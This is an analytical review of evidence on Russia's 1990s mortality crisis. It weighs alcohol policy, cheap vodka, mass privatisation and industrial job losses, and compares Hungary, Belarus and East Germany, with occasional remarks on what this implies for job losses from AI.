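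The estimate that the campaign prevented 400,000 deaths a year looks too high. It comes from a regression in which each extra litre of alcohol drunk per head before the campaign was associated with roughly 0.2 fewer deaths per 1,000 people during it. Multiplying this by a typical region's consumption, about 14.4 litres, gives 2.9 fewer deaths per 1,000, or some 400,000 a year. This assumes the effect per litre is the same even down to regions where nobody drinks. But Russia's crude death rate fell by only 1.2 per 1,000 between 1984 and 1986. It would have risen by 0.4 had the earlier trend continued, which brings the effect to 1.6 per 1,000, or around 230,000 lives saved a year. That would still make the campaign one of the most successful public health measures anywhere.

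The same multiplication gives 2.15 million extra deaths for 1992 to 1995. Russia had only about 2 million excess deaths from all causes between 1990 and 1995, so the regression, taken literally, would account for all of them. It is good evidence that harder-drinking regions fared worse, but a poor basis for attributing any particular share of the excess deaths to alcohol.

Even if the end of the campaign had returned the death rate fully to its 1970 to 1984 trend, about 2 deaths per 1,000 people would remain unexplained in 1994. Deaths that the campaign had postponed might account for some of them, but these can't outnumber the lives it saved, and they would be unlikely to come in a second wave between 1998 and 2003. Alcohol consumption in 1993 was only slightly above its 1984 level, so if alcohol accounts for the rest, people must have been drinking in more dangerous ways, with longer binges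 or worse liquor.

### Cheap vodka

The political scientist Daniel Treisman proposed a related explanation in 2010. As Azarova and colleagues summarise it, he argued that Russian politicians remembered how much people had resented Gorbachev's campaign and repeatedly stopped the price of vodka from rising with other prices. Vodka became cheap relative to other goods, including beer, and people drank more of it.

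In Treisman's regional figures, which run from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, the death rate of working-age men was about 1 per cent higher where an average month's income bought 10 per cent more vodka. This relationship implies that deaths would rise by only about 12 per cent if vodka became three times as affordable. The rate of premature death among Russian men actually rose by more than two thirds between 1990 and 1994. The effect of vodka's affordability may have been stronger in those years, when the change was sudden and nationwide, but his figures start too late to show whether it was.

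In April 1982 the Soviet government raised the minimum price of vodka by half, and men's life expectancy rose by six months that year, which suggests that price matters. But Azarova and colleagues cite survey research which found that when vodka prices rose, Russians drank more moonshine and their total alcohol consumption stayed the same. Grigoriev and Andreev think the 1982 increase worked better than most because the government was also cracking down on home distilling.

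### The reply

Azarova and colleagues reject both explanations as major causes of the crisis in European Russia. Three of the four had already written studies blaming rapid privatisation, the rival explanation, and their reply ends by defending those results. Neither side was neutral going into the dispute, but that is no reason to dismiss the reply's criticisms, which rest mostly on the other researchers' own data.

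For their main test, they split Russia in two and ran the same regressions on each part. One part was 18 or 19 eastern regions with about a fifth of the population, which they call the Far East, though it includes Novosibirsk, Omsk and much of the rest of Siberia. In these regions, heavier drinking before 1985 was associated with far more deaths in the 1990s, but with hardly any lives saved during the campaign. They calculated that there were 50 times as many excess deaths in the 1990s as deaths averted during the campaign, so the excess couldn't have been people whom the campaign had kept alive. In the rest of Russia, they found no consistent rebound.

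The split is less damaging than they suggest. They chose the eastern group by finding the regions that influenced the result most and adding some of their neighbours, and removing the observations that contribute most to a result usually weakens it. Among the other 62 regions, the harder-drinking ones still had significantly fewer deaths in every campaign year tested and significantly more in 1994, the worst year of the crisis. The estimate for 1994 is larger than in Russia as a whole, but the remaining years show no clear effect.

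Their treatment of the vodka price has a similar problem. They infer that affordability was related to deaths only in the east, because the relationship was statistically significant there and insignificant elsewhere. But the two estimates were nearly the same size. The one for the other regions was slightly larger, and was insignificant only because it was less precise. Both estimates, however, are only about half as large as Treisman's original figure, which was already small.

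A stronger objection is that Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the campaign's effect on drinking in each region from how much the region drank beforehand, assuming that heavy-drinking regions cut back most. Azarova and colleagues used the actual fall in drinking instead. Regions where drinking fell further had fewer deaths during the campaign but didn't have more deaths afterwards, as they should have if the campaign had merely postponed deaths.

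The same pattern appeared in 534 medium-sized towns in European Russia, with 21.5 million inhabitants. Death rates in the 1990s were lower in towns in regions where drinking had fallen most, and also in towns where vodka was more affordable. The second result probably has more to do with wages than with vodka, since people can afford more of everything where pay is higher. The price of vodka alone had no clear effect. The town records begin in 1991, so they can't show how many lives the campaign saved there, and all the alcohol figures are for whole regions rather than individual towns.

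Hungary had no anti-alcohol campaign in the 1980s, yet men's life expectancy there fell from 66.2 to 64.9 years between 1988 and 1994, and the death rate of men aged 35 to 39 rose by 45 per cent. Evidently, something other than the end of a campaign can raise deaths among working-age men. But Russian men lost more than 6 years of life expectancy, compared with 1.3 in Hungary, so causes that Hungary didn't share could explain much of Russia's decline.

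Azarova and colleagues also point out that women's life expectancy fell most in the same regions as men's, although women drank much less. This is weaker evidence against alcohol than it seems, because women's life expectancy tracked deaths from alcohol poisoning almost as closely as men's did over the two decades to 2003. The smaller number of deaths among women is also consistent with alcohol as a cause, since fewer women drank dangerously.

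### What survives

Both sides accept the fact that the campaign saved a great many lives. Ending it must have caused some deaths, because people began to drink again. It is much less certain that large numbers of the deaths it had postponed occurred in the early 1990s, and the share of 32 to 49 per cent is best treated as one disputed estimate. Cheap vodka probably contributed, but there is little regional evidence that price had a large effect.

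The economic collapse could still have been a cause. People in harder-drinking regions may have been more likely to turn to vodka when their wages stopped. Those regions would then have had more deaths in 1994 even without Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, and Bhattacharya and colleagues' regression would have produced much the same results. They controlled for official employment, but that measure doesn't capture unpaid leave and late wages, through which the shock reached most Russian workers.

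*The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy* treats alcohol and the economic shock as acting together. Controls on alcohol disappeared almost overnight, at the same time as jobs, savings and public order, and harmful drinking rose sharply. This account seems the most likely, and if it is right, it makes little sense to argue over what percentage of the deaths each cause explains. Suppose cheap alcohol alone would have caused 1 extra death per 1,000 people, the economic shock alone another 1, and the two together 4. Removing either cause would have prevented 3 of the 4 deaths, so 75 per cent of the deaths could be attributed to each. If the account is right, the harm from a wave of job losses, including any that AI brings, could also depend heavily on which dangerous substances are cheap at the time.

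### The recovery after 2005

At 2005 death rates, 37 per cent of Russian men would die before age 55, compared with 7 per cent of British men. Zaridze and colleagues report that spirits consumption in Russia and the death rate of Russian men under 55 both fell by about a third over the following years. Russian men's life expectancy rose by 6.6 years between 2003 and 2013.

The government had begun to regain control of the market in 2000 by setting up a state alcohol company, Rosspirtprom. A law of July 2005 then tightened the rules on making and selling alcohol and drove many small producers out of business. Manufacturers had to add unpleasant substances to industrial alcohol so that people wouldn't drink it, which probably mattered a good deal given how dangerous such products were in Izhevsk. In the summer of 2006, cheap alcohol ran short for a time, and deaths fell at once. The shortage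 was partly accidental. Officials hadn't prepared properly for the new rules, the tax stamps that bottles needed were in short supply, and Russia had banned wine from Georgia and Moldova.

Later measures were more conventional. Russia introduced a minimum price for vodka in 2010, banned shops from selling alcohol late at night from 2011, and raised the duty on spirits in steps. It reversed some of the price increases when the economy weakened in the mid-2010s.

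Grigoriev and Andreev doubt that these policies deserve most of the credit. Alcohol-related deaths in Russia began to fall after 2003, before the main law, and fell sharply in 2007 and 2010, when no new measure seems large enough to explain the drop. Deaths from liver cirrhosis kept rising for years. The rules of the 2000s were also mild by Soviet standards. In 1972 the government limited sales to between 11 a.m. and 7 p.m., which was stricter than the new limits, and this had no noticeable effect on mortality. Grigoriev and Andreev accept that policy contributed in 2006, but cite research suggesting that this contribution was a small part of the whole decline.

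Tastes were also changing, and younger Russians drank less vodka and more beer than their elders. Among men under 50 living with a partner, the amount drunk on a typical drinking day fell by about a third between the mid-2000s and 2008–2012. Higher prices and fewer kiosks may have encouraged this, but the younger generation's different habits would have had some effect anyway.

Belarus, unlike Russia, kept its state monopoly on alcohol throughout. Alcohol poisoning deaths there kept rising until 2005, without the sharp peak in 1994 and subsequent recovery seen in Russia. Between 1986 and 2003, life expectancy fell by 5.1 years for Belarusian men and 6.3 years for Russian men. The monopoly evidently did not stop people from drinking themselves to death, although it may have prevented a sudden flood of cheap liquor like the one in Russia in 1992.

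Deaths in Belarus fell in 2006 and 2007, after a campaign against moonshine and alcohol substitutes. Progress then stalled until 2011, when the government raised duties, increased fines for home distillers and tightened the law on drink-driving. In 2012 men's life expectancy rose by two years, almost as much as during Gorbachev's entire campaign. Causes closely linked to alcohol accounted for about two thirds of the improvement among working-age adults, and cirrhosis deaths fell by about a third.

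Grigoriev and Andreev suggest that the measures of 2011 coincided with a decline that was already under way. In their view, the 1985 campaign set off long waves in the number of very heavy drinkers, and deaths fall when that group shrinks. This is possible, but nobody has counted the group, and such a large fall straight after a new campaign looks more like an effect of policy than a coincidence. Grigoriev and Andreev also admit that yearly figures are too coarse for a proper statistical test. Their doubts are more convincing for Russia, where the decline began too early and lasted too long for the rules of 2005 and 2006 to be the main cause. Nemtsov, in *Mortality in Russia in light of the reduction in alcohol consumption*, judges the later Russian measures more effective than Gorbachev's, whose benefits were short-lived, but says that both increased the drinking of illegal alcohol.

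Much of the improvement after 2003 had little to do with alcohol. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy* divides the gain in men's life expectancy from 2003 to 2017 into 3.5 years associated with falling deaths from alcohol poisoning and 5.4 years that were not. For women, the figures are 2.0 and 3.8. In the previous two decades, life expectancy had hardly changed independently of alcohol. The rest of the gain probably came from better emergency care for heart patients, better control of blood pressure and less smoking, which helped older people in particular.

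Alcohol still kills many Russians, but recent evidence suggests the danger is concentrated in a small group. *Alcohol and cause-specific mortality in Russia* (Mitkin, Brenn and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,629 participants in the Know Your Heart study, aged 35 to 69, in the northern city of Arkhangelsk from 2015–17 until April 2023. They included 272 patients recruited from a hospital ward that treats alcohol problems. These patients died at 3.2 times the rate of low-risk drinkers, and at 9.4 times the rate from accidents, poisoning, suicide and other external causes. Their median age at death was 55. Harmful drinkers outside the hospital group also seemed to have a higher risk, but only 16 of them died, too few to be sure.

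These estimates adjust for blood pressure, cholesterol and other signs of heart disease. Without this adjustment, the patients' estimated overall risk rises only from 3.2 to 3.8 times that of low-risk drinkers, so these factors explain little of the difference. The better heart care that has lengthened the lives of older Russians will probably do much less for people who drink this heavily.

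## Fast privatisation and factory closures in Russia and Hungary

Several of the researchers who rejected the alcohol explanations already suspected another cause, which was how fast governments had handed state industry to private owners. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009), published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, brought the idea to a wide audience. Researchers first debated it using whole countries, then single towns, and later also asked whether the loss of factory jobs had done more harm than the change of owners.

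### The country comparison

Stuckler and colleagues defined mass privatisation as the transfer of at least a quarter of large state firms to private owners within two years. Governments did this by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares, or by giving shares to a firm's own managers and workers. The researchers examined whether age-adjusted death rates among men aged 15 to 59 rose when a country ran such a programme, using data from about 25 post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They adjusted for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and initial differences between countries.

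Mass privatisation was associated with 12.8 per cent higher death rates. If the method is sound, the data are reasonably compatible with an increase of anywhere from 7.9 to 17.7 per cent (the 95 per cent interval). When the researchers used yearly privatisation scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a public lender to the region, the increase was 7.8 per cent. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that the main estimate amounted to about one million deaths.

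Even if this estimate is right, it leaves most of the Russian crisis unexplained, because the rate of premature death among Russian men rose about five times as much between 1990 and 1994.

Stuckler and colleagues suggested that privatisation killed people partly by putting them out of work. In their data, privatisation was associated with a 56 per cent rise in male unemployment. This seems to be a relative increase, so a rate of 5 per cent would become about 8 per cent.

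They also found that the link between privatisation and deaths was weaker in countries where more people belonged to a social organisation, such as a trade union, church or club. Where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to one, the estimated effect was only 3.4 per cent and not statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from −5.4 to 12.3 per cent, so the effect in these countries could have been nil or almost as large as the average.

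People with more social ties plausibly cope better when they lose a job. But membership was probably higher in Central Europe than in the former Soviet Union. If so, the 45 per cent line partly separates these two regions, which also differed in how deep their recessions were, how strong their governments were and how people drank.

### What the critics found

Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, tried to reproduce the link Stuckler and colleagues had reported between mass privatisation and higher mortality. They looked only at the former Soviet Union because the original study had found no positive link in Central and Eastern Europe, which is an important limit on its claim. The Czech Republic, for example, distributed much of its industry through vouchers, and its death rates fell.

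Earle and Gehlbach then changed the analysis in three ways. They rebuilt the variable for mass privatisation, which didn't match its published definition (a jump from 1 to 3 on the EBRD's index). They allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths. And they let each country have its own long-term trend in mortality. Each change alone greatly weakened the link between privatisation and mortality, and any two together removed it. With a two-year delay and country-specific trends, privatisation appeared to lower mortality.

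The coding error is the hardest of these points to answer, because the criticism assumes only that the data should fit the article's own definition. The delay is more debatable. People can start to fear for their jobs as soon as a government announces a sale, and a binge or a heart attack can follow within days. But Stuckler and colleagues stressed unemployment, and new owners would normally take time to dismiss people. Separate trends are a demanding test when each country has at most 14 years of data, because a trend line can absorb a real effect that builds up gradually. Still, the finding is fragile because it disappears under several reasonable choices. The negative estimate is just as fragile, so it does not show that privatisation saved lives.

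Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, used the same data and also rejected the result, because they found several problems in the data and thought the assumed timing was implausible. The Russian programme ran from December 1992 to June 1994. Russian men lost about a year and a half of life expectancy in 1992, when hardly any shares had changed hands. They lost another four and a half years in 1993 and 1994, so the timing rules out privatisation as the cause of the early loss but not of the later one.

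Gerry added in a later article, *The journals are full of great studies* (2012), that researchers must consider why some countries privatised quickly and others didn't. A government might sell its factories quickly because the economy is collapsing. The collapse could then cause both the sale and the deaths, and researchers using a regression could easily attribute the deaths to the sale.

Writing for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle also described a study of whether privatised firms dismissed large numbers of workers. He and two colleagues tracked nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism, over periods of up to 20 years, and compared privatised firms with state firms in the same industry and year. Firms sold to foreigners generally took on more workers, often 10 to 30 per cent more. Firms sold to domestic owners kept roughly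 the same number, or slightly more in Russia.

This is much better evidence about layoffs than a comparison of 25 countries, and it weakens the unemployment explanation considerably. But Russian privatisation could still have been harmful. Russian firms with new domestic owners became less productive and produced less than similar state firms but kept their workers, so they may well have had less money for wages. The method also can't detect any harm that privatisation did to state and private firms alike, for instance by weakening the government's finances.

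In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) found no sign that deaths in the early 1990s rose more in Russian regions that had privatised more. They also found little support for a link between privatisation and unemployment across countries. In a letter to a newspaper, *Call for future studies is not the same as robust evidence*, Sachs disputed the other proposed way that privatisation could have raised deaths, through the loss of the clinics and services that state firms had run. Sachs had advised the Russian government and was hardly neutral, but he correctly pointed out that Stuckler and colleagues had claimed robust evidence that privatisation reduced access to health care when their article had only recommended the question for future study.

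### The authors' replies

*Did mass privatisation really increase post-communist mortality?* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2010) replied to critics, complaining that they had misrepresented basic mortality data and that leading advocates of privatisation had written offensive letters. *The disappearing health effects of rapid privatisation* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2012) answered Gerry, and its subtitle asks whether his criticism was "statistical obscurantism". According to Gerry's rejoinder, *Re-revisiting the mass privatisation–mortality debate* (2012), Stuckler, King and McKee restated their main facts and methods, compared Russia with Belarus, and presented regressions meant to show that their critics had tortured the data. They also objected that the critics had offered no better explanation.

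Gerry was right to reject that last complaint, because a critic can show that evidence doesn't support a claim without knowing the true cause.

The comparison with Belarus, which didn't carry out mass privatisation, is stronger. Men there lost less life expectancy than Russian men in the early 1990s. But Belarus also kept its state monopoly on alcohol, which may explain the difference. Its slower reforms also didn't prevent a long decline in life expectancy.

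Stuckler told the broadcaster RFE/RL that journalists had been wrong to report mass privatisation as a direct cause of the deaths, because a statistical study can hardly ever establish causation. But his article had called it "a crucial determinant" of the differences between countries. The country data can't support such a strong claim, because there are so few countries and the result depends so much on coding and timing. The data don't rule out a smaller effect, but a better test had to compare places that were more alike.

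### Twenty Russian towns

In 2017 Azarova and colleagues, including King, Stuckler and McKee, published such a test. They studied 20 mono-industrial towns in European Russia, each with 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants. In 1991 one enterprise in each town employed more than 7.5 per cent of the entire population, and the next largest employed no more than a third as many people. In ten of the towns, private owners received at least 90 per cent of the main firm's shares within two years. In the other ten, they received less than half in every two-year period between 1992 and 1998. The researchers left out towns between these limits to maximise the contrast.

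A simple comparison would mislead if the towns that privatised fast had been sicker or poorer to begin with, so the team used propensity score matching. They calculated how likely each town was to have privatised fast, based on conditions at the start of the reforms. They then paired each fast town with the slow town whose likelihood was closest, used no town twice, and kept the ten closest pairs. *Mortality in Transition* lists the eight conditions: the death rate, deaths from alcohol poisoning, population, the ratio of dependants to people of working age, average wages, doctors per head, housing space and air pollution. Other matching methods changed only one or two of the towns selected.

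Official records couldn't show how individual residents had worked, drunk and smoked in the 1990s, so the team asked their relatives. Between November 2014 and March 2015, interviewers visited every fourth household on their routes and asked people about their parents, two eldest siblings and, for women, first husbands or long-term partners. Usable interviews at 13,932 of 21,494 households provided information on 38,339 relatives. The team then excluded relatives who had died before 1992, had been younger than 20 or older than 69 that year, or had lived elsewhere for most of the decade, along with anyone whose details were incomplete. This left 12,086 men and 7,081 women.

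By the end of 1998, 10.6 per cent of the men in the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow ones. The table shows how much higher death rates were in the fast towns, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Adjusted for | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15% (3 to 29) | 16% (−5 to 40) |
| Age, education and occupation | 17% (5 to 31) | 17% (−3 to 42) |
| All of these, plus poverty, marital status, drinking and smoking | 13% (1 to 26) | 18% (−3 to 43) |

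The total effect may be better estimated by the 17 per cent figure than by the 13 per cent for which the study became known. If fast privatisation led men to drink more or broke up their marriages, adjusting for drinking and marriage removes part of that harm from the estimate. The data on habits are also poor, because they describe the lives of men who had died by 1998 up to their death, but survivors' habits up to 20 years later. Azarova and colleagues advise caution about the fully adjusted figure.

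In the table, the effect on women is about the same size as the effect on men, although they describe it as weaker. The effect on women is not statistically significant because only 406 of the women died, compared with 1,190 of the men.

Two checks support the result. Between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation, death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ. They also did not differ among relatives who had lived elsewhere for much of the 1990s, as one would expect if something about the towns in those years was responsible. Among men in the towns, the death rate was still 18 per cent higher in the fast towns from 1999 to 2006.

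### How much weight the towns can bear

The evidence is still weaker than one might expect from the number of interviews, because the result depends on about 70 extra deaths across ten towns. By the end of 1998, 534 men in the fast towns had died, compared with the roughly 466 who would have died at the slow towns' death rate.

Most of the calculations also treat the men as independent, although men in the same town share a hospital, a police force and other local conditions. When the researchers allowed for these shared conditions in the 17 per cent estimate, the interval widened from 5–31 to 1–36 per cent. They didn't report the same check for the 13 per cent estimate. If its interval widened by as much, it would run from about −3 to 31 per cent, which includes zero.

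People also forget things over 20 years. A daughter will usually remember roughly when her father died but may not know how often he drank in 1995. The survey also missed families that had moved away or died out, perhaps including some of the worst affected. Azarova and colleagues saw no reason why these errors should differ between fast and slow towns. That's reasonable for memory but less certain for migration, because people may have been quicker to leave a town whose factory had failed. Healthy people leaving would make such a town look deadlier than it was, while families leaving after a father's death would make it look safer.

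None of the eight conditions used for matching describes the factory itself. The state may have kept its shares longest in certain industries, such as defence, or in firms with better prospects, and workers in those firms might have fared differently whoever owned them. Azarova and colleagues cite research that political choices, rather than economic weakness, mainly determined the speed of privatisation, but they had no data on industries or firms to check this in the towns they studied.

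Fast privatisation probably did raise deaths in these towns, though the evidence is far from conclusive. It can't have caused most of the Russian crisis on its own. If premature male deaths in the 20 towns rose by two thirds, as they did in the whole country, and half of the men lived in fast towns, a 13 per cent gap between the groups would mean that deaths rose by nearly 60 per cent in the slow towns and nearly 80 per cent in the fast ones. This gap would not include any harm that the national programme did to all towns equally.

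### Where the industrial jobs went

A state-owned plant can close and a privatised one can keep its workers, so some of the same researchers turned to deindustrialisation, a large and lasting loss of industrial employment in a place. *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023) compares towns within Hungary and within Russia. An earlier working paper, *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (2021), reports the estimates in detail.

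Manufacturing employment in Hungary fell by 41 per cent between 1987 and 1995, from 1.45 million to 0.85 million. (The working paper gives 53 per cent, apparently because it treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) Russian industrial employment fell by only 25 per cent over the same years.

For Hungary, the team chose 52 medium-sized industrial towns and again interviewed people about their relatives, this time with an 85 per cent response rate. They compared 16 towns that had lost at least half of their industrial jobs between 1989 and 1995 with 36 that had lost less. Men in the towns with heavier losses had 21 per cent higher odds of dying in those years than men in the other towns, after adjusting for age, education, smoking, drinking, marital status and several features of the towns. My rough calculation from the published error gives a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 34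 per cent.

 

That is about the same extra risk as the study found for frequent drinking. Hungary's age-adjusted male death rate rose by 6.5 per cent between 1989 and 1993, and a 21 per cent increase in 16 of the 52 towns would raise the average across all 52 by about as much. The sample leaves out Budapest and the villages, so this comparison shows only that the estimate is plausible in size.

The team also checked deaths in the same towns from 1985 to 1988, before the closures. Men in the towns that later lost the most jobs already had about 8 per cent higher odds of dying. This difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the towns had started out alike. But the estimate is imprecise. The men's odds could have been anywhere from 10 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher, so some of the later gap may have existed before the closures.

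Death records for the 52 towns provide separate evidence that doesn't depend on memory. Following each town over time, the team found that each further 1 per cent loss of industrial jobs went with 1.74 more male deaths a year per 100,000 inhabitants. A typical town lost about 40 per cent of its industrial jobs, which would mean about 70 more deaths per 100,000, or roughly a tenth of the initial rate. The timing also fits, because Hungarian death rates peaked in 1993 and fell once the job losses slowed.

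In Hungary, men in the towns with the most industry in 1989 had lower odds of dying over the next six years. This counts against another theory, from the sociologist William Cockerham and others, who blame the deaths on unhealthy habits in the industrial working class that socialism had created. If those habits were the main cause, the most industrial towns should have fared worst.

### A much smaller effect in Russia

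The Russian half of the study covers 514 towns with 20.9 million inhabitants from 1991 to 1999. Each further 1 per cent loss of industrial jobs was associated with about 0.5 more deaths a year per 100,000 people, a statistically strong but very small effect. By 1994 Russia had lost 17 per cent of its 1991 industrial jobs, which by this estimate would mean about 9 more deaths per 100,000, whereas the actual death rate rose by about 450 per 100,000 between 1990 and 1994.

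Scheiring and colleagues emphasise that a typical variation in industrial job loss had an effect of similar size to a typical variation in alcohol consumption. But the average consumption in their data is only about 5 litres of pure alcohol per head, a third of the usual estimates for those years, so it probably leaves out moonshine and other unrecorded drink. They also measured alcohol by region and jobs by town. The similarity is therefore little evidence of which mattered more.

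Job loss explains the national figures even less well. Industrial employment fell by another 24 per cent from 1994 to 1998, more than in the previous three years, but men's life expectancy was recovering.

These numbers probably understate the harm. The Russian death records combined men and women of all ages. More importantly, the number of jobs was a poor measure of the shock because Russian firms kept workers on without paying them properly. Industrial production fell by 35 per cent between 1990 and 1993, but industrial employment fell by only 9 per cent. The comparison also leaves out whatever affected all the towns equally. So the study shows that differences in job losses between Russian towns explain very little of the crisis, but it can't measure the effect of the wider industrial collapse.

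### What Hungarian workers remembered

*Deindustrialization, social disintegration, and health* (Scheiring and King, 2022) explores how closures might harm health, using 82 long interviews recorded in 2016 and 2017 in the Hungarian towns of Ajka, Dunaújváros, Salgótarján and Szerencs. The interviews were mostly with skilled and semi-skilled workers who had been about 36 years old in 1989. Forty of the interviewees had been unemployed at some point since then, 21 of them because their plant had closed.

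Few interviewees described outright poverty. Ten described severe hardship in their own lives, including a woman who had stolen firewood from the forest after losing her job. Depression came up in 40 interviews and stress in 29, often together with shame. A widow said her husband had been good at his work, lost his job, and drank until his ulcer perforated. A former security guard at the Salgótarján steelworks remembered four men who had hanged themselves after they were dismissed.

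People who stayed in work also struggled. New jobs often paid less, offered little security and required more effort. One man found out only when he caught pneumonia that his employer had never paid his health insurance. Another had started his own business and worried so much that he could hardly sleep.

The interviews also suggest what people missed from the old factories. Housing came up in 28 interviews and company holidays in 26, but factory doctors in only four. Thirty-four people remembered a strong community at work, and 20 said such ties had since broken down. If belonging to organisations protects people, as Stuckler and colleagues suggested, a factory closure may remove some of that protection just when people need it.

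These accounts can't establish how common any of this was. The researchers found many of the interviewees through trade unions, local associations and one another. The people worst affected had died, and the others were looking back over 25 years, some with obvious nostalgia. Only six of the 82 interviewees said they drank to cope with stress, but the interviewers didn't ask everyone the same direct question. The interviews are most useful for showing that a closure could hurt people through shame, insecurity and isolation even when they had enough to eat.

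### Speed, ownership or lost work

Whether fast privatisation or factory closures did the harm matters for AI, because AI could put many people out of work without changing who owns any firm.

Comparing the matched towns can't separate the effect of fast privatisation from the effect of less state ownership. In towns where less than half of the shares changed hands in any two years, privatisation was slower, but the state may also have kept a larger stake for much of the decade. The study included too few towns to show whether a town whose whole factory was sold gradually over six years did as well as one whose factory was never sold, or as badly as one whose factory was sold at once.

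Some evidence suggests that state ownership itself helped, but it concerns a later period. In a 2018 study of Hungary, Scheiring, King and others found that from 1995 to 2004, women had lower odds of dying in towns where the state had kept more of the local industry. Scheiring and King suggest that state-owned plants kept more of their jobs and some of the childcare and other services that families relied on. When such services closed, women usually took over the work. This explanation is reasonable, but the finding can't account for the crisis of the early 1990s, which mainly killed men and was over in Hungary by 1995. The state may also have kept the plants that were most likely to survive.

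The evidence that job loss contributed to deaths is strongest in Hungary, where interviews about relatives and official death records agree, but the researchers warn against treating the association as proof of cause. In Russia, Earle's firm data make it unlikely that privatisation killed many people through layoffs. It could still have done so through lower or delayed wages, lost services and fear about the future, all of which could affect people who kept their jobs.

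Hungary's experience suggests that job losses need not be nearly as deadly as the Russian crisis. Hungary lost industrial jobs faster than Russia, but its men lost only about a fifth as much life expectancy. Scheiring and colleagues think that Hungary's welfare system explains much of the difference. In the early 1990s, a Hungarian who lost a job could draw benefits for up to two years, at 70 per cent of previous earnings for the first six months, and many older workers retired early. In Russia, only 12 per cent of the unemployed received any help in 1992, and the average benefit in 1993 was 12 per cent of the average wage.

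Unemployment benefits may have mattered in the Hungarian towns. Each extra percentage point of registered unemployment was associated with 1.7 per cent lower odds of death among men, possibly because people registered to claim benefits. But this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. Hungary also had lower inflation than Russia, a stronger government and no sudden influx of cheap vodka, and comparing two countries can't show how much each of these contributed.

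## East Germany, the Czech Republic and Poland: rapid change without a lasting rise in deaths

East Germany lost jobs even faster than Hungary, and its government spent far more on the people who lost them. Its record helps show whether money can prevent the deaths that came with job losses elsewhere. Poland and the Czech Republic also changed quickly, but without a rich partner to pay for the transition.

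### The jobs

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. East Germany adopted the West German mark on 1 July 1990 and became part of the Federal Republic on 3 October. Wages were converted one to one, although East German workers produced only about a third as much as western ones. Their employers suddenly faced western costs and competitors, and most could not survive.

A government agency called the Treuhand took over East Germany's state-owned firms in 1990, with orders to sell or close them. By the end of 1994 it had dealt with some 12,000 firms, closing about 3,700 and passing most of the others to private owners. Buyers often shut the old factory and built a modern one next door, which needed far fewer workers. Manufacturing employment fell by about 80 per cent.

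Burda and Hunt (2001) report in *From Reunification to Economic Integration* that total employment in East Germany fell by 35 per cent between 1989 and 1992, and output by roughly 30 per cent. The share of East Germans aged 18 to 65 with a job fell from 83 per cent in 1990 to 65 per cent in 1999. In the West it stayed at 73 per cent, so more than half of the eastern decline brought employment down from the planned economy's unusually high level to the western one.

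East Germany's official unemployment rate was 10 per cent in 1991 and 16 per cent in 1994. *The Transition's Mortality Crisis in East Germany* (Riphahn and Zimmermann, 1997) cites a broader estimate of more than 40 per cent for 1992, which includes people on short hours, people in retraining and those who had moved west. About 300,000 older workers took early retirement that year, and nearly half a million accepted an allowance that supported them until they reached pension age. Riphahn and Zimmermann think younger and middle-aged workers with few skills got much less help.

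### The money

By 2004 West Germany had sent more than €1.2 trillion east, around €80 billion a year, or roughly €5,000 a year for every East German. Half of it went on social benefits such as pensions and unemployment pay, according to an estimate cited in *Societal consequences of AI-induced labour-demand shocks* (London, 2026), a blog post that treats East Germany as a guide to mass unemployment with income support. Much of the rest paid for public services and infrastructure. In 1992 the government spent 46 billion marks on unemployment compensation in the East, as much as it spent in the far more populous West.

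Median disposable income in the East settled at 85 per cent of the western level. Sinn (2002), in *Germany's Economic Unification*, estimates that real incomes in the East matched those in the West by about 2000, and that a third of the money spent in the East came from the West. Lower eastern prices probably explain part of the difference between the two income estimates. Pensioners did best. By 1998 the average eastern household's pension was 11 per cent larger than the average western one, largely because eastern women had spent more years in paid work.

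### A short rise in deaths, mostly among men

Riphahn and Zimmermann reproduce estimates of East German life expectancy for each year around reunification:

| Year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 70.1 | 76.3 |
| 1990 | 69.2 | 76.2 |
| 1991 | 69.4 | 76.6 |
| 1992 | 70.0 | 77.3 |

Men lost 0.9 years of life expectancy in 1990 and had regained nearly all of it by 1992. About 3,900 more men died in 1990 than would have died at 1989 death rates, and about 2,100 more in 1991. Women's life expectancy hardly fell.

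Deaths among East German men rose from 91,091 in 1989 to 94,654 in 1990 while the population was shrinking. Some researchers suspected that the higher death rate was a statistical illusion, because so many young and healthy people were moving west and leaving a frailer population behind, but emigration can't increase the number of deaths.

The recovery was uneven. The next table shows men's deaths per 1,000 at selected ages.

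| Age | 1989 | 1991 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 30–34 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 40–44 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 50–54 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 60–64 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| 70–74 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 52.0 |

The death rate for East German men in their early forties was still about a quarter higher in 1994 than in 1989. The study's figures show that men over 50 already had lower death rates than in 1989, although Cornia's foreword extends the lasting rise to all men between 25 and 60. East Germany therefore avoided a lasting rise in deaths overall, but not every group had recovered within five years. The rise among men in their early forties was still much smaller than in Russia, where the death rate of men aged 40 to 44 more than doubled.

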